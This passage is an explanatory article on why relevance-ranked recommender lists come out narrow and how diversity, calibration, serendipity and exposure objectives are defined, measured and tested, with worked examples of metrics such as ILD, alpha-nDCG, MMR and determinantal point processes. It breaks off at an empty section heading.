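# Diversity, calibration, serendipity and exposure objectives in recommender systems: choosing, measuring and testing them

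## Why recommenders that rank by relevance produce narrow lists

A recommender system is software that picks a few items for a particular person from a catalogue too large to look through, such as films on a streaming service or products in a shop. Most of these systems predict how likely the person is to want each item and rank the items by that prediction. This works well for each item on its own, but the items in the resulting list tend to be too alike. Researchers have therefore proposed additional objectives to counter this, including diversity, calibration, serendipity and fair exposure. The lists are narrow mainly because of how engineers build these systems and how researchers evaluate them.

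### From records of behaviour to a ranked list

Recommenders learn from logs of what people did. Mancino, Di Fazio and colleagues (2026), in *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems*, define an interaction as any recorded event that links a user to an item. Ratings and likes express an opinion directly. Clicks, views and purchases are far more plentiful but give only indirect evidence of preference, and a missing record proves very little. A viewer who has never played a western may dislike westerns or may never have come across one.

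A model learns from this log to give each pair of user and item a relevance score, which predicts how likely that user is to want that item. In large services, a fast retrieval step first draws a candidate set from the catalogue, and a slower, more accurate model then scores only those candidates. The experiments in *Decision-Oriented Recommendation Reranking* (2026) use candidate sets of 20 to 200 items. Social media platforms start with more. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) found from the platform's published code that X gathers about 1,700 posts when a user opens the main feed, both from accounts the user follows and from strangers.

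The score often combines several predictions. X's model estimates the probability that the user will like a post, reply to it, repost it and so on, and the score is a weighted sum of these probabilities. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, give the weights from the 2023 release as 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. A post with a 10% chance of a like, a 2% chance of a reply and a 1% chance of a repost would get 0.5 × 0.10 + 13.5 × 0.02 + 1.0 × 0.01 = 0.33 from these three terms. X has since cut the reply weight to 5.0 but still uses a weighted sum.

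Whatever the weights, a post's score does not depend on the other candidates. X (2026) explains in the documentation for the code it released in May that candidates cannot influence one another during ranking, which keeps scores consistent and lets the system store them for reuse. So if a user likes chess and the candidate set contains forty good chess posts, all forty get high scores, and none scores lower because of the other thirty-nine.

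X corrects for this afterwards, with a component that lowers the scores of repeated authors. This order is common. *E2E-GRec* (2025) describes the typical industrial pipeline as candidate generation, ranking and then re-ranking, with diversity, fairness and revenue considered only in the last stage. Re-ranking reorders or replaces items after relevance scoring so that the list as a whole meets another objective.

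The order of the final list matters because users give less attention to items further down. Greenwood and Garg (2026), in *Paper Skygest*, run a feed on the social network Bluesky that shows posts about research papers, newest first, without predicting users' interest. Users were still four times as likely to like the post at the top as one that never rose above fifth place, though some of that gap may come from the top post's freshness. Friedberg, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Estimation of Position Bias in Recommender Systems Using Marketplace Instruments*, isolated the effect of rank more carefully, on LinkedIn's page of people the user may know. They used past experiments that had moved candidates up or down the page for reasons unrelated to how much the viewer would want to invite them. Moving up one place raised the probability of an invitation by 3.8 to 6.3 percentage points,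 assuming that each step up has the same effect.

This position bias also distorts the click log, which becomes the training data for the next model. An item that ranked high by luck then looks more relevant than it is, and Friedberg and colleagues warn that the error can compound with each update.

On pages with several rows, position still affects which items people see, but attention declines less regularly than in a single column. In *Following the Eye-Tracking Evidence*, Kang, de Rijke and Oosterhuis (2026) analysed the gaze of 87 people choosing films from rows that scroll sideways, as on Netflix. People looked at the top-left film on 90.82% of 2,375 screens and at the leftmost film of the sixth row on about 57%. But attention had a second peak at the top right, and after a swipe people looked from right to left. De Leon-Martinez, Kveton and colleagues (2025) analysed the same recordings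 in *Riding the Carousel* and found that people tend to start at the top left and move back and forth between the top two rows unusually often.

### How researchers grade a list

The usual grade is accuracy, meaning agreement between the list and what the person in fact chose. Three metrics recur:

- Precision is the share of the recommended items that the person chose.
- Recall is the share of the person's chosen items that appear in the list.
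- Normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG) gives each chosen item a credit that shrinks with the logarithm of its rank, and divides the total by the best total that any ordering could reach.

If a list of ten films includes four of the twenty that a person later watched, its precision is 40% and its recall is 20%. In the usual form of nDCG, a watched film counts for 1 at the first rank, 0.5 at the third and 0.33 at the seventh. This discount assumes that people read from the top down, so it fits a single column better than the rows of films that Kang and colleagues studied.

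All three metrics add up hits one item at a time, so two nearly identical films that the person would have watched count as two successes, just as two very different films would.

Researchers usually obtain these grades by offline evaluation: they hide part of the stored log, let the system make recommendations from the rest, and check how many of the hidden items it recovers. More than 70% of published recommender studies rely on this method, according to a 2023 review by Zangerle and Bauer that Mancino and colleagues cite. It is inexpensive, repeatable and needs no live users, but it can undervalue varied lists because it counts a film that the person would have loved but never came across as a miss. A user study instead asks recruited participants to try a system or judge its lists. It can measure satisfaction or trust but is usually small and short. A field experiment randomly assigns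 people to different rankings, on a real service or in their own feeds, and records what they do. Companies routinely run such experiments as A/B tests, but outsiders rarely have the access to do so.

### How the most accurate list loses an interest

Optimizing for accuracy can narrow a list even when the data are clean and the model is correct. *Calibrated Recommendations* (Steck, 2018), a paper from Netflix, shows this with a thought experiment that needs only arithmetic.

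A user has played 70 romance films and 30 action films, and no film belongs to both genres. The system must recommend ten films and is scored on how many of them appear among the user's hidden plays. Suppose at first that it knows only the two proportions. If it guesses romance every time, it is right 70% of the time. If it guesses romance 70% of the time and action 30% of the time, it is right 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time, so the more accurate policy is to recommend no action films.

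Real systems know more than that, so Steck lets the films differ in popularity. The probability that the user plays a given film is now the probability of choosing its genre times the probability of choosing that film within the genre:

p(film | user) = p(film | genre) × p(genre | user)

Suppose a user chooses romance films 70% of the time and action films 30%. The chance that they play a given film is its genre's share multiplied by the film's popularity within that genre, and the most accurate list of ten contains the films with the highest chances. An action film is therefore included only if the best one is more likely to be played than the tenth-best romance film. Steck took the popularity gap from MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings, where the top film in a genre is about 2.1 times as likely to be chosen as the tenth. The user is 70/30, or about 2.33, times as likely to choose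 romance as action. Since 2.33 / 2.1 ≈ 1.11, the tenth romance film is still about 11% more likely to be played than the best action film, so the most accurate list contains no action films.

The calculation assumes that the top romance film and the top action film are equally popular within their own genres. The margin is also small. With a 65:35 history, the leaning would be 1.86, less than 2.1, and the best action film would replace the tenth romance film. The example therefore shows that an interest making up almost a third of someone's viewing can disappear from the list, not that a second interest always does.

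Sorting causes the problem, so better modelling does not fix it. Steck illustrates this with latent Dirichlet allocation, a statistical model in which a person first draws a genre and then draws a film from that genre. Even if people really chose this way and the system had learned every probability correctly, sorting films by probability would still fill the top of the list with romance. Drawing films at random by the same two steps would preserve the 70:30 balance on average, but it would sometimes put an improbable film near the top, which would lower accuracy. Average accuracy also does not reflect that the all-romance list is useless to this user on the three evenings out of ten when they want action.

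Steck then looked for the effect in actual viewing records by training a standard model for accuracy on about 10 million plays by some 140,000 MovieLens users. He compared each test user's top 50 recommendations with that user's history and found that the mismatch varied widely among users. Among the tenth with the largest mismatch, documentaries made up about 3% of viewing but almost none of the recommendations. Musicals and westerns were similarly under-represented, while action, adventure and crime were mostly over-represented. Because these users were selected for their large mismatch, the results show that crowding out happens but are weak evidence of how it affects a typical user. Steck adds that on a shared account, the interests that disappear may be those of the person who watches less. He also warns that unbalanced lists could gradually narrow a user's tastes. This is plausible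 because clicks feed back into training, but a test on stored records cannot show it.

Lists can also be narrow within a genre. Ziegler, McNee and colleagues (2005), in *Improving Recommendation Lists Through Topic Diversification*, describe how an Amazon customer who had bought many of Hermann Hesse's books might find that the top five recommendations were all by Hesse. One of the researchers was getting only Robert Heinlein, and another only Tolkien. Each suggestion was reasonable on its own. They explain why such lists disappoint with an idea from economics, that each additional glass of a favourite drink is worth less to the drinker than the one before. A relevance score computed for one item at a time doesn't account for that decline.

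### Objectives that compare

What a single item's score leaves out is comparison, and the objectives that researchers have added differ in what they compare.

Diversity is how much the items within one list differ from each other. The standard measure, intra-list diversity, is the average distance between all pairs of items. If there were only two genres, a list of ten films would score highest with five romances and five action films. Calibration is how closely the list matches the user's own history, so a calibrated list for Steck's viewer would have seven romances and three action films. Serendipity is high when an item is both unexpected and valuable to the user, such as a documentary that the romance viewer would never have looked for but enjoys. Exposure objectives compare the attention that creators can expect from their items' positions in all users' rankings. Normative diversity,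 used mainly for news, is how well a list meets a public standard, such as the range of viewpoints that citizens need under a stated idea of democracy.

These aims can conflict. The most diverse list for the viewer contains too much action to be well calibrated, and a perfectly calibrated list may contain only items the viewer had already thought of.

Many of these objectives use a technique that Jaime Carbonell and Jade Goldstein proposed in 1998 to make search results less repetitive. It chooses results one at a time, weighing the relevance of each against its similarity to those already chosen. In 2005 Ziegler and colleagues applied the same kind of step-by-step selection to book recommendations, cutting fifty candidates down to ten, and found that readers' satisfaction could rise while accuracy fell. In 2018 Steck adapted the 1998 method, replacing the penalty for similarity with a penalty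 for departing from the user's past mix of genres. In each case the designer sets a weight between 0 and 1 that determines how much the added objective counts against relevance. Steck writes this weight as λ, while Ziegler and colleagues call it the diversification factor, Θ<sub>F</sub>.

Adopting or judging such an objective raises three questions. The first is what its metric measures. Ziegler and colleagues suggested the average popularity of the recommended items as a simple measure of serendipity, with lower popularity indicating more serendipity. This measures obscurity, so a list of obscure films that nobody would enjoy scores very well. The second is whether the objective changes what people watch, read or think. For calibration, there is almost no evidence either way. *Calibrated Recommendations* (2025), a later survey with the same main title as Steck's paper, found that 88% of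 the studies it covered were offline, 8% were user studies, and one paper reported an online experiment. The third is whether a system can meet the objective superficially. For example, a penalty on repeated authors would not catch ten accounts that all post the same joke.

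## Deciding what variety is meant to achieve

Designers add variety to recommendations for at least five reasons. They may want to hedge against uncertainty about what the user wants right now, relieve the boredom of seeing similar items, help people discover things they would not have looked for, give lesser-known creators a chance, or show citizens a range of views. A list that serves one of these purposes can fail another. For example, ten romance films by ten first-time directors give newcomers exposure but don't help a viewer who wants an action film tonight.

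People use the same objective for different purposes. The 2025 survey *Calibrated Recommendations* found that researchers use calibration to pursue diversity, correct bias and improve fairness. Practitioners differ too, even within one organisation. For *Diversity of What?*, Vrijenhoek, Daniil and colleagues (2024) interviewed twelve people at a publicly funded Dutch broadcaster, news organisation and library, and asked them to pick a diverse set of five items from fifteen. All but one talked about balancing categories or topics, but their organisations wanted different things from variety. The library hoped to offset a catalogue in which many of the books were by white American men. The news organisation wanted to show readers important stories they had missed. The broadcaster wanted viewers both to recognise themselves and to meet unfamiliar people and ideas, and one employee there said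 that colleagues confused personalised recommendations with a plurality of perspectives. Twelve interviews are too few to show how common each view is, but they show that a team told to "make it more diverse" still has to make most of the design decisions.

### Hedging when the system is unsure

Web search gives the clearest case for hedging. In an example from *Ranking with Diverse Intents and Correlated Contents* (2013), nine similar results each have a two-thirds chance of being relevant to the next user, and a tenth, different result has a one-third chance. Sorting by probability puts the tenth result last, so users who need it must scroll past nine others. Moving it to second place makes the results only slightly worse for the majority, because the second of nine similar results adds little to the first.

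In *Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations*, Peng, Raghavan and colleagues (2023) worked out how much variety this reasoning justifies. Their central assumption, which they call a consumption constraint, is that people use only a few of the items they see. For example, a person watches one film in an evening, and a recruiter interviews a handful of candidates.

In their model, each item has a type, such as a film genre. On any occasion the user wants exactly one type, and the probability that it is type t is p<sub>t</sub>, the type's likelihood. Items of other types are worth nothing. Items of the wanted type have random values with a known distribution, but the values themselves are unknown when the system chooses what to show. The system shows n items, and the user benefits only from the best k. The problem is to choose the n items that maximise the expected total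 value of those k.

Suppose first that the user uses every item in the list, so k = n. The list's expected value is then the sum of the items' expected values, so an item's contribution doesn't depend on what else is in the list. Steck's viewer wants romance 70% of the time and action 30% of the time. If a film is worth 1 on average when it is in the wanted genre and 0 otherwise, each romance film contributes 0.7 and each action film 0.3, so the best list contains only romance.

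Now suppose the viewer watches one film, so k = 1. Another romance film helps only if the viewer wants romance and the film is better than every romance film already in the list. That becomes less likely as the list gains romance films, and at some point an action film helps more.

With one further assumption, this reproduces Steck's 70:30 standard. Let the values of films in the wanted genre follow an exponential distribution, in which higher values are steadily rarer, with a mean of 1. The expected value of the best of a films is then

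1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/a

so the a-th film in a genre raises the expected best by 1/a. Weighting by the chance that the viewer wants the genre, the a-th romance film adds 0.7/a and the b-th action film adds 0.3/b. The successive romance films add 0.70, 0.35, 0.23, 0.18, 0.14, 0.12 and 0.10, and the first three action films add 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10. These are the ten largest contributions, since an eighth romance film would add only 0.09 and a fourth action film 0.08. The best list of ten therefore has exactly seven romances and three action films.

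The same ratio holds for longer lists. The sum above grows like log a, so the system is in effect maximising 0.7 log a + 0.3 log b, where a + b = n. At the maximum, swapping a film of one genre for one of the other gains nothing, so 0.7/a = 0.3/b. The solution is a = 0.7n and b = 0.3n.

The two ways of valuing a list rank the mixed list and the romance list in opposite orders. The best film in the mixed list of ten has an expected value of 2.37, compared with 2.05 for the best film in a list of ten romances. If we add up the values of all ten films instead, the romance list has the higher total, 7.0 to 5.8.

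### How much variety the model calls for

The 70:30 result depends on the exponential distribution. To describe the other possibilities, Peng and colleagues use a homogeneity parameter, γ, which links each type's share of the list to its likelihood:

share of type t = p<sub>t</sub><sup>γ</sup> / (p<sub>1</sub><sup>γ</sup> + … + p<sub>m</sub><sup>γ</sup>)

where m is the number of types. At γ = 0 all types get equal shares, and at γ = 1 each type's share equals its likelihood. As γ goes to infinity, only the likeliest type remains. For the same viewer and a long list, their theorems give these mixes:

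| Values of films in the wanted genre | γ | Romance : action |
|---|---|---|
| Each film either satisfies or does not, with the same probability | 0 | 50:50 |
| Uniform between zero and a maximum | 1/2 | 60:40 |
| Exponential | 1 | 70:30 |
| Heavy-tailed (Pareto distribution with α = 2) | 2 | 84:16 |

When the value of a film to the viewer has an upper limit, a few romance films will probably include one close to it, and further romances can add little. The remaining places are worth more if they go to action films, in case the viewer wants action that evening. When values have a heavy tail, a few films are far better than all the rest, so adding another film from the likelier genre may still give the viewer an exceptional one. A Pareto distribution gives γ = α/(α − 1), so the mix becomes more homogeneous as α falls towards 1 and the tail gets heavier. A designer applying this would need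 to know whether users want something good enough or a rare favourite.

These mixes are limits for long lists, and short lists should be less varied. If each film in the wanted genre has a 40% chance of satisfying the viewer, the best list of ten has six romances and four action films, although the limit is an even split. For a viewer who wants romance 90% of the time, the best list of five has no action films. With uniform values, the 60:40 mix remains about right even if the user uses more than one item, as long as they use less than roughly 40% of a long list.

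One surprising theorem applies when types differ in reliability. Let q<sub>t</sub> be the probability that an item of type t satisfies someone who wants that type, independently of the other items. To maximise the chance that the user finds at least one satisfying item, a long list should give each type a share proportional to 1 / log(1/(1 − q<sub>t</sub>)). Less reliable types therefore get larger shares, and a type's popularity does not affect its share.

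Peng and colleagues illustrate this with grocery shops, which give more space to ice cream than to milk although more customers want milk. Suppose that 70% of shoppers want milk and any one milk product satisfies 90% of them, while 30% want ice cream and any one flavour satisfies 20% of them. The best way to fill ten places on the shelf is with two milks and eight ice creams, because two milks already satisfy 99% of milk buyers and ice cream buyers need more choice.

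A recommender's predictions may be less reliable in one category because it knows less about that category. If it predicts taste in romance well and taste in documentaries badly, it may need to offer more documentaries than the user's history suggests, and a calibrated list would then contain too few. The extra documentaries don't help if they are near-copies of each other, because someone who dislikes one will probably dislike them all.

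### How far the conflict with accuracy is real

Researchers often treat accuracy and diversity as opposing goals. Peng and colleagues argue that they conflict partly because standard accuracy metrics count every hit, as if the user were going to use every item on the list. Some definitions of the two goals also make a conflict almost unavoidable. *HiMARS* (2026) measures accuracy by how similar the recommended items are to those the user has rated, and diversity by how dissimilar they are to each other. For a user who has rated mostly romances, the list that scores highest on accuracy will be full of similar films.

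The same problem affects metrics designed to reward diversity. Many of them score a list separately for each thing the user might want, then average the scores, weighted by probability. *Diversification as Risk Minimization* (Takehi, Diaz and Sakai, 2025) proves that for precision and other metrics that add up items' relevance, this average is identical to the ordinary score. In its example, 51% of users mean one thing by a query and 49% mean another. Two results that suit the majority score 0.51 on average relevance, although they leave 49% of users with nothing. One result of each kind gives every user something relevant but scores 0.50. If only the best result for each user counted, the mixed pair would score 1.00 and the first pair 0.51.

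Takehi and colleagues instead propose minimising the average loss among the worst-served intents, such as the worst 10%. On two web search collections and a set of film ratings, this cut the loss by about 20% to 30% compared with sorting by relevance. The best result was a 33% cut with a 2% drop in average relevance, on Japanese search data with lists of 25. In other settings, protecting minority interests this way lowered average relevance by up to 10%. The film test used people's actual ratings instead of predictions, so it does not show how well the method works when a recommender's predictions are wrong.

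Airbnb's test with real users suits the theory because a search there usually ends in one booking or none. Haldar, Abdool and colleagues (2022), in *Learning To Rank Diversely At Airbnb*, explain that ranking by booking probability filled the first page with the cheaper listings that most guests prefer. They trained an additional model on searches in which guests had passed over the top listing and booked another. The ranking system then used this model to lower the scores of listings that resembled those already placed. In an A/B test, nDCG rose by 1.5%, bookings by 0.29% and the total value of bookings by 0.8%. The variance in price among the top eight results rose by 3.4%, so accuracy improved alongside a modest increase in variety.

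Airbnb's earlier attempts to spread listings across bands of price, location or amenities had mostly made results worse. Some listings rose merely because they belonged to the right band, despite being worse in other ways. Peng and colleagues' model takes the types as given, but in practice a designer has to find the differences that matter to users' choices.

The conflict also depends on how quickly quality falls within a type. Peng and colleagues assume that the chance of the i-th best film satisfying the viewer falls roughly in proportion to i<sup>−α</sup>. With α = 0.5, maximising the chance of at least one hit splits a long list evenly between romance and action, while maximising the number of hits splits it 84:16. When α is above 1, the two objectives give the same mix, because good romances run out so quickly that switching to action also increases the number of hits.

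The number of items the user needs is a useful guide for setting a trade-off weight. *On the Mathematical Relationship between Expected n-call@k and the Relevance vs. Diversity* (Lim, Sanner and Guo, 2016) studies the 1998 method that chooses results one at a time, and derives the weight that gives the best chance of at least j relevant results. That weight, applied to the penalty for similarity, is 1/(j + 1), which is one half if the user needs one result and one quarter if the user needs three. The derivation assumes that each item covers a single subtopic, so these numbers are a starting point for testing.

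### Purposes that hedging does not cover

Peng and colleagues assume that users don't value variety for its own sake. If two lists contain the same best film, a user who watches one film values them equally. They chose this assumption to show that variety can be optimal even without such a preference. *Diversified Multinomial Logit Contextual Bandits* (2026) includes the preference, using a model in which people are more likely to choose an item when the set around it is more varied. The algorithm learns the strength of this effect from users' choices, but its mathematical guarantees depend on the assumption that people choose this way.

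The model also does not account for the order of the list. Kleinberg, Ryu and Tardos (2023) address this for calibration in *Calibrated Recommendations for Users with Decaying Attention* by assuming that attention falls with each position. For choosing an objective, the model's more important limitations are that it covers a single occasion, treats the user's preferences as fixed and counts only the user's benefit.

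**Satiation** develops over repeated use. *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects* (2020) models it as a drop in the value of a song with repeated listening. *CIRS* (2022) looked for the effect among 7,176 users of a video app, measuring satisfaction by the share of each video they watched and the time they spent in its comments. Satisfaction was lower when the app had recently shown a larger number of similar videos or had shown them closer together. Diversity within a list is a suitable objective here, but a system must also vary its lists over time, because a list with ten genres scores well every day even if its ten items never change. Success would mean that satisfaction and return visits hold up over weeks, compared with a control group. Adding categories may not be enough. In interviews for *Practitioners Versus Users* (2022), some users complained of boredom, but some also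 found mixed-category lists "messy" and wanted novelty within their existing interests.

**Discovery** requires a change in what the user knows about or likes, so estimates of current preferences are a poor guide and serendipity is the objective that fits best. Discovery succeeds when people choose and enjoy things they would not otherwise have found, and ideally look for more. Recommending such items is not enough, so *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a study of Netflix, measures variety in what people watch, using each title's share of total viewing. But that measure would also show high variety if every subscriber watched only one niche series, each a different one, so a test of discovery must follow individuals.

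**Giving creators a chance** calls for an exposure objective, with success measured across all users' rankings. Takehi and colleagues note that fair exposure for groups of items does not ensure variety for the user. Haldar and colleagues likewise separate fairness from giving guests the best choice, and say their method can diversify only where doing so increases bookings. A platform that wants to support new hosts even if it loses some bookings needs a separate objective and a stated standard, such as equal exposure or exposure in proportion to quality. The platform would succeed if creators' actual share of attention met that standard.

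**Public debate** fits the hedging model least. If a reader never wants articles from the other side, a list that maximises the reader's expected value contains none of them. The case for including them has to rest on a view of what citizens need, so normative diversity is the fitting objective. Success would mean that people read a wider range of views and that their knowledge or attitudes change in the way the stated aim requires. *Ideological Isolation in Online Social Networks* (2026) warns that users may disengage if diversified recommendations seem irrelevant, and suggests adjusting the amount of variety to each person's tolerance. This might keep more people reading, but it would give the least variety to those who tolerate it least, who may be the people the policy is meant to reach.

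Each purpose therefore needs its own objective and its own evidence:

| Purpose | Objective that fits | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hedging | Value of the best few items, or diversity within the list | More visits end in a satisfying choice |
| Relieving satiation | Diversity within and between lists | Satisfaction and return visits hold up over weeks |
| Discovery | Serendipity | Individuals choose and value things they would not have found |
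| A chance for creators | Exposure | Attention across all users meets a stated standard |
| Public debate | Normative diversity | People read more widely, and knowledge or attitudes change as intended |

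## Measuring and raising diversity within a list

When the purpose is to hedge or to relieve boredom, the usual measure is intra-list diversity (ILD), the average distance between pairs of items. Its formula is:

ILD = (sum of d(i, j) over all pairs) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Here n is the number of items and d(i, j) is the distance between items i and j, usually 0 for identical items and 1 for items with nothing in common. A list of ten items has 45 pairs. Ziegler and colleagues measured the opposite, intra-list similarity, and summed the similarities of all pairs instead of averaging them, so their scores are comparable only between lists of the same length. Neither measure depends on the order of the list.

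### How the distance changes the result

The designer chooses the distance used in the formula. For films with genre labels, a common choice is Jaccard distance, which is one minus the fraction of the two films' combined labels that they share. For example, a list might contain Notting Hill (comedy, romance), Pretty Woman (comedy, romance), Titanic (drama, romance) and Die Hard (action, thriller). Notting Hill and Titanic have three different labels between them and share one, so their distance is 1 − 1/3 = 0.67. Averaging the distances over all six pairs of films gives an ILD of 0.72.

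Now suppose that viewers have also given each film four tags. Notting Hill and Pretty Woman share only "Julia Roberts" out of seven different tags, so their distance rises from 0 to 0.86. Pretty Woman also shares "wealth gap" with Titanic and "Los Angeles" with Die Hard. A third option is to learn a vector (a list of numbers) for each film from viewing records, so that films with the same audience get similar vectors. The distance is then often one minus the cosine of the angle between the vectors. With invented but plausible values for the vectors, the three distances compare like this:

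| Pair | Genres | Tags | Learned vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notting Hill, Pretty Woman | 0 | 0.86 | 0.10 |
| Notting Hill, Titanic | 0.67 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Pretty Woman, Titanic | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.20 |
| Notting Hill, Die Hard | 1 | 1 | 0.70 |
| Pretty Woman, Die Hard | 1 | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| Titanic, Die Hard | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| **ILD** | **0.72** | **0.93** | **0.40** |

The list is the same in all three columns, so an ILD of 0.93 in one study and 0.40 in another, using different distances, doesn't show which system gives more varied recommendations. Which films count as alike also depends on the distance. Pretty Woman is as far from Notting Hill as from Die Hard when distance is measured by tags, so maximising tag distance would not stop a system from showing two romantic comedies together.

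Even a detailed, human-made classification can produce strange distances between items. Ziegler and colleagues measured the similarity of books with Amazon's taxonomy of 13,525 topics, which Amazon had built for browsing rather than for measuring similarity. Some branches sorted authors by initial, so two science fiction novels counted as more alike if their authors' surnames began with the same letter. Ziegler and colleagues thought the effect was small because these branches lay deep in the taxonomy.

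### Alternatives to the average

ILD is an average, so it can be high even when two items are near-duplicates, as Notting Hill and Pretty Woman are by genre. Dispersion avoids this by taking the smallest distance between any pair. The example list has a dispersion of 0 by genre. Replacing Pretty Woman with Alien (horror, science fiction) raises it to 0.67, while ILD rises from 0.72 to 0.94. Dispersion works poorly with coarse labels, though, because most lists of twenty films include two with identical genres and would score 0.

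Category coverage is the number of categories with at least one item in the list, or that number as a share of all categories. The original four films cover five genres, which is 25% of the genres in a catalogue with twenty. This measure is easy to explain, but it doesn't reflect how evenly the items are spread across categories. A list of nine romances and one western covers as many genres as a list with five of each.

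Entropy does reflect balance. If p<sub>c</sub> is the share of the list in category c, then

entropy = −Σ p<sub>c</sub> log<sub>2</sub> p<sub>c</sub>

A list of nine romances and one western has an entropy of 0.47, a 7:3 split has 0.88 and an even split has 1. But entropy treats all categories as equally different, so five crime films and five thrillers score the same as five crime films and five musicals.

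None of these measures depends on whether the user wants the items, so a list of random films would score well on all of them. α-nDCG combines diversity with relevance by changing how nDCG gives credit. An item earns credit for each of the user's interests that it serves, and that credit is multiplied by 1 − α for every earlier item that served the same interest. The usual rank discount then applies.

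Suppose that α is 0.5 and a viewer likes both romance and action. The first film in each genre earns a credit of 1, the second 0.5 and the third 0.25, and the discounts for the first three ranks are 1, 0.63 and 0.5. The order romance, action, romance scores 1 + 0.63 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.88, the best possible total, so its α-nDCG is 1. Two romances followed by an action film get 0.97, and three romances get 0.77. Ordinary nDCG would give all three lists a perfect score. However, α-nDCG requires data on which interests each item serves for each user, and researchers often have only genre labels instead.

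### Building a list with maximal marginal relevance

After choosing a diversity measure, a designer needs a way to raise it without losing too much relevance. Trying every list is impractical because there are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten items from 100 candidates. Most methods are therefore greedy, which means they fill one place at a time with the best remaining item and never change earlier choices.

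The oldest of these methods is maximal marginal relevance (MMR), which Carbonell and Goldstein (1998), in *The Use of MMR, Diversity-Based Reranking for Reordering Documents and Producing Summaries*, proposed for search results. Each remaining candidate i gets the score

(1 − λ) × relevance(i) − λ × (highest similarity between i and any item already chosen)

The candidate with the highest score takes the next place in the list. Here λ is the weight on diversity, so λ = 0 gives the ordinary ranking. Carbonell and Goldstein put λ on relevance instead, so their λ = 0.3 is a weight of 0.7 here. Software packages differ too, so a designer who copies a value should check whether it weights relevance or diversity.

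Suppose that the four films have relevance scores of 0.90, 0.85, 0.80 and 0.60, and that similarity is one minus the genre distance. Notting Hill takes first place. The others then compete for second place:

| Candidate | Relevance | Similarity to Notting Hill | Score at λ = 0.3 | Score at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretty Woman | 0.85 | 1 | 0.30 | −0.08 |
| Titanic | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.23 |
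| Die Hard | 0.60 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.30 |

Titanic comes second at the lower weight and Die Hard at the higher one. Either way, Pretty Woman drops from second place to last.

The formula works poorly when relevance and similarity have different scales. If relevance is a click probability between 0.01 and 0.05, even a small λ makes the ranking depend almost entirely on similarity. A second problem is that the penalty depends only on the most similar earlier item, so a tenth romantic comedy gets no larger a penalty than the second. Once the list has one film from every genre combination among the candidates, every remaining film gets the full penalty and the rest of the list is ordered by relevance.

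The original user evidence for MMR was slight. Carbonell and Goldstein asked five undergraduates to search with the ordinary ranking and with MMR, labelled only as methods R and S. Four of the five chose MMR for a final search task. The students tended to prefer MMR for exploring a topic and the ordinary ranking for looking at closely related documents. Carbonell and Goldstein therefore suggested starting a search with a weight on diversity of about 0.7, then refining the query and lowering the weight to about 0.3.

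### Merging two rankings

Ziegler and colleagues avoided the problem of scales by using ranks instead of scores. Their method starts from the 50 most relevant books and keeps the first. For each later place, it ranks the remaining books by how little they resemble the books already chosen, taken as a set. It then computes

(1 − Θ<sub>F</sub>) × relevance rank + Θ<sub>F</sub> × dissimilarity rank

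and picks the book with the lowest result. The diversification factor Θ<sub>F</sub> is the trade-off weight.

One book might rank fifth for relevance but fortieth for dissimilarity, and another twentieth for relevance but third for dissimilarity. At Θ<sub>F</sub> = 0.2 their results are 12.0 and 16.6, so the more relevant book is preferred. At 0.3 they are 15.5 and 14.9, so the more unusual book is preferred. However, ranks don't reflect the size of the gaps between books, so a drop from fifth to twentieth place counts the same whether the twentieth book is almost as relevant as the fifth or much less relevant.

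### Why a determinant is larger for dissimilar items

A determinantal point process (DPP) scores a list as a whole by assigning a probability to every possible set of items. Liu, Soni and colleagues (2021) describe its central property as assigning higher probabilities to more diverse sets. The model stores relevance and similarity in a square matrix called a kernel. A set's probability is proportional to the determinant of the submatrix containing the rows and columns for its items.

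For two items with relevance q<sub>1</sub> and q<sub>2</sub> and similarity s, that part of the kernel has q<sub>1</sub>² and q<sub>2</sub>² on its diagonal and q<sub>1</sub>q<sub>2</sub>s in the other two cells. The determinant is the product of the diagonal cells minus the product of the others:

q<sub>1</sub>²q<sub>2</sub>² − (q<sub>1</sub>q<sub>2</sub>s)² = q<sub>1</sub>²q<sub>2</sub>²(1 − s²)

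If both relevance scores are 1, the determinant is 1 for unrelated items, 0.75 at a similarity of 0.5, 0.19 at 0.9 and 0 for identical items. Geometrically, each item is an arrow whose length is its relevance, and similar items point in similar directions. The determinant is the squared area of the parallelogram between the two arrows, which is large when they are long and close to perpendicular, and zero when they point the same way.

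To choose a companion for Notting Hill, we compare q²(1 − s²) for the other three films. We can leave out Notting Hill's relevance because it multiplies all three scores equally. If we measure similarity by genre, Pretty Woman scores 0, Titanic 0.57 and Die Hard 0.36, so we choose Titanic. With the learned vectors, the similarities are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 and the scores are 0.14, 0.23 and 0.33, so we choose Die Hard.

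With three or more items, a DPP can also account for redundancy that MMR ignores. Suppose a list already has a romance and a thriller that are unrelated to each other, and a romantic thriller has a similarity of 0.7 to each. MMR uses only the highest similarity, so it penalises the romantic thriller exactly as much as a film with a similarity of 0.7 to the romance and 0 to the thriller. With relevance scores of 1, the determinant for the three items is 1 − 0.7² − 0.7² = 0.02 with the romantic thriller and 0.51 with the other film. Viewers may not find the romantic thriller that redundant, though.

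Finding the set with the largest determinant is also too slow for large candidate sets, so systems usually build it greedily, adding the item that increases the determinant most. YouTube used this kind of approximate selection on its homepage. In *Practical Diversified Recommendations on YouTube with Determinantal Point Processes*, Wilhelm, Ramanathan and colleagues (2018) argued that hand-written rules are poor models of how much variety people want, and instead trained a DPP on examples of users' preferences. On live homepage traffic, they found substantial increases in both short-term and long-term engagement. They also warned that a model whose definition of diversity doesn't match users' perceptions can easily make the recommendations seem worse.

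Pinterest, where people browse and save images, ran the opposite test by removing the DPP that reordered its main feed from 2021. *Evolution of Multi-Objective Optimization at Pinterest Home feed*, a 2026 post by He, He and colleagues on the company's engineering blog, reports that the time users spent fell by more than 2% after the first week.

### What readers thought of more varied lists

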